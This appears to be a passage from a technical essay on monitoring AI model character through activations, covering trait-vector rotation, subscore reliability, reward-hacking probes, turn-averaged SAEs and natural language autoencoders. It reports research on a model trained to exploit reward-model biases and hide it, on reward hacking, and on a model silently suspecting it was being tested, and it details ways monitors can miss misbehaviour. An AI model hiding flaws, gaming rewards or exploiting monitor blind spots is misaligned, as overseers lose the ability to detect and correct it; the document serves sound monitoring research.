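Both pairs explain 65% of the variance and imply the same correlations, such as 0.65 between kind and friendly and 0.33 between kind and precise. An analyst could therefore report either a dominant axis of good character or two equally important factors, warmth and competence, and no one could determine from the data which is right. Varimax, a common method of rotation, chooses axes on which each trait has either a large weight or a small one. This makes the factors easier to name but doesn't improve the fit.

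Rotating the components can change whether a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a training run moves a model by 2 standard errors along general good character and not at all along the other component. After rotation, the same change is 1.41 standard errors on warmth and 1.41 on competence. With a threshold of 1.96 on each component, the unrotated monitor raises an alarm and the rotated one does not. The sum of squares is 4 either way, so an alarm based on it doesn't depend on the rotation.

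Names for components need the same kind of testing as names for single traits. Geng and colleagues projected the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters onto their trait vectors and compared the profiles with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 over all 385 traits, and 0.40 over the 195 traits whose relations to other traits best matched human ratings. On those 195 traits, 7% of characters had a negative correlation, because the profile reflected how the character talks rather than what the character is like. Human raters saw Little John as a warm companion, but his profile was cold and self-interested because his lines are blunt. A polite model with bad intentions could be wrongly scored as warm for the same reason.

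### When a trait reading is worth reporting

Educational testers have long faced a similar choice between a profile and a summary. A test for teachers may give a total score and separate subscores for reading and mathematics. Each subscore is based on fewer questions than the total, so it is noisier. *Module 32 Subscores I A Statistical Overview* (2025) shows that several subscores that testing programmes report are of inadequate quality.

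Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a criterion based on the true subscore, the average a person would get over many equivalent tests. A subscore adds value only if it estimates the true subscore better than the total does. Each estimate gets a score for how much of the squared error it removes, compared with guessing the average for everyone:

value of the subscore = reliability of the subscore

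value of the total = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from real differences rather than noise. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) divides the first value by the second and treats a subscore as more valuable than the total when the ratio is above 1.

We can apply the same calculation to a trait profile, with training runs in place of people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the honesty and power-seeking readings each have a reliability of 0.70 and the summary axis has one of 0.95.

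| Trait | True correlation with summary | Value of the trait reading | Value of the summary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Power-seeking | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 2.0 |

The developer would estimate a run's honesty better from the summary than from the honesty reading itself, but the power-seeking reading is well worth reporting. Doubling the number of independent measurements would raise the honesty reading's value to 0.82 and the summary's to only 0.79, so the honesty reading would then be worth reporting too.

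Haberman also considered estimates that combine a subscore with the total. If the errors in the honesty reading and the summary are independent, the best combination has a value of 0.85, higher than either alone. So a reading that fails the test can still improve an estimate.

How reliable a reading is depends on what the developer wants to know. Kaplan's readings varied much more between training seeds than between sets of prompts, so the same honesty reading could be very reliable for describing one checkpoint but much less reliable for describing what a dataset does to models in general.

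The criterion also needs enough runs. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method ignores sampling variability. Sinharay's *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (2019) addressed this with statistical tests. With 48 independent runs, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.94. The summary's value could then be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.84, a range that includes the honesty reading's 0.70.

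A more basic limitation is that the criterion measures accuracy averaged over all runs. If honesty nearly always moves with the other traits, the summary will predict it well on average. But the summary will be wrong when honesty falls alone, which may be the case a safety monitor most needs to catch. A failed test is therefore a good reason not to report small differences in honesty between ordinary runs, but a weak reason to stop measuring it.

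### Components learned from labels

PCA ignores whether a run was dangerous, but a supervised component uses that information, for example by choosing the weights that make the combined reading vary most closely with the misalignment rate. Nghiem and colleagues built such a component with ridge regression on seven traits. Its results were mediocre, which shows that labels alone don't guarantee a good axis.

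Probes for one well-defined behaviour are the simplest case. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. A probe like this needs examples of the behaviour in advance, and it isn't trained to detect other kinds of misconduct.

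Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels for training, but unlike PCA, they don't reduce the number of directions. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one token. Their quality scores can also mislead, because a few coordinates with extremely large values can dominate the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore separates out the direction of PC1 when examining SAEs for ten models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an SAE that reproduced only the largest coordinate would account for most of the variance while describing nothing about the model's character.

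### Turn-averaged SAEs

An ordinary SAE with 128 active features per token produces 32,000 feature readings for a 250-token answer, many of them about particular words or grammar. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over each turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on the averages, so the same answer has 128 active features. Averaging removes most of what changes from token to token and keeps what persists, such as topic, style and tone. Persona vectors are computed from averages over a response for much the same reason.

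In one chat transcript, the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The per-token features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles.

Der and colleagues compared three designs, including a nested SAE that learns both kinds of feature. Error in the table is the squared reconstruction error divided by the activation's squared length. A judge model tried to match each feature list to the correct one of ten texts, and chose which of two lists described a text more completely. For the per-token and nested SAEs, the last two columns show results from the better way of combining tokens.

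| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens | Correct matches | Completeness comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.10 | 1.80 | 74% | 88% |
| Per-token | 0.36 | 0.16 | 95% | 67% |
| Nested | 0.12 | 0.17 | 71% | 32% |

The turn-averaged list beat the best per-token list in 79.7% of direct comparisons. The summary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which presents the work as preliminary, gives 77%. Claude models wrote the feature descriptions and reference summaries and judged the comparisons, so shared preferences may have affected the result. Turn-averaged features also scored higher than the same per-token list on a separate measure based on text embeddings, but by a smaller margin, 0.663 to 0.617.

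The error of 1.80 on single tokens is worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would give an error of 1. Turn-averaged features therefore can't show where in an answer something happened, and they may miss brief events. If a model lies for ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer, those tokens make up only 1% of the average. The method seems better suited to dispositions than to isolated acts, though Der and colleagues didn't test it on drift between training checkpoints.

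They tested it on a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself. When they traced the repetition back through the turn-averaged features, they found ones for jailbreak prompts, nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. The per-token features led them to "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, whereas all the methods so far describe it as amounts of items on a list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short passages of text. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that text alone. Training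 rewards the verbaliser for text that allows an accurate reconstruction.

Such a system might develop a private code, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

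The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from an audit of a model with a planted flaw. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI agents then investigated the model with different tools. Those with an NLA could identify the underlying cause without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, which an ordinary list of traits would also have lacked.

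The NLA had an advantage because the researchers built it from the flawed model itself. It didn't help the agents find significantly more of the odd habits. Its output also depended on the layer. NLAs at a later layer produced text that mentioned particular biases but not their common cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only 4% of ordinary coding transcripts were flagged. More realistic prompts tended to lower the flag rate, and steering the model towards thinking it was being tested raised it. The rate is useful for comparing conditions, but it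 isn't the probability the model assigns to being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing did.

The most serious known error in NLA descriptions is confabulation. They often include false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Claims are more often true when they describe general themes or recur over several tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, so it's less clear how far these patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also miss information that the model can't put into words.

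NLAs also require a lot of compute. They use about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Projecting an activation onto a trait direction takes only one dot product.

The two methods can work together. A developer can read NLA descriptions of a few suspicious passages, notice a recurring theme, and build a direction for it. The developer can also get a direction more quickly by using the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a task where the system prompt rewarded even numbers, reconstructed both versions, and took the difference between the two activations. Steering along that difference made the model much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. They didn't test whether such a direction would also work as a monitor.

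In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
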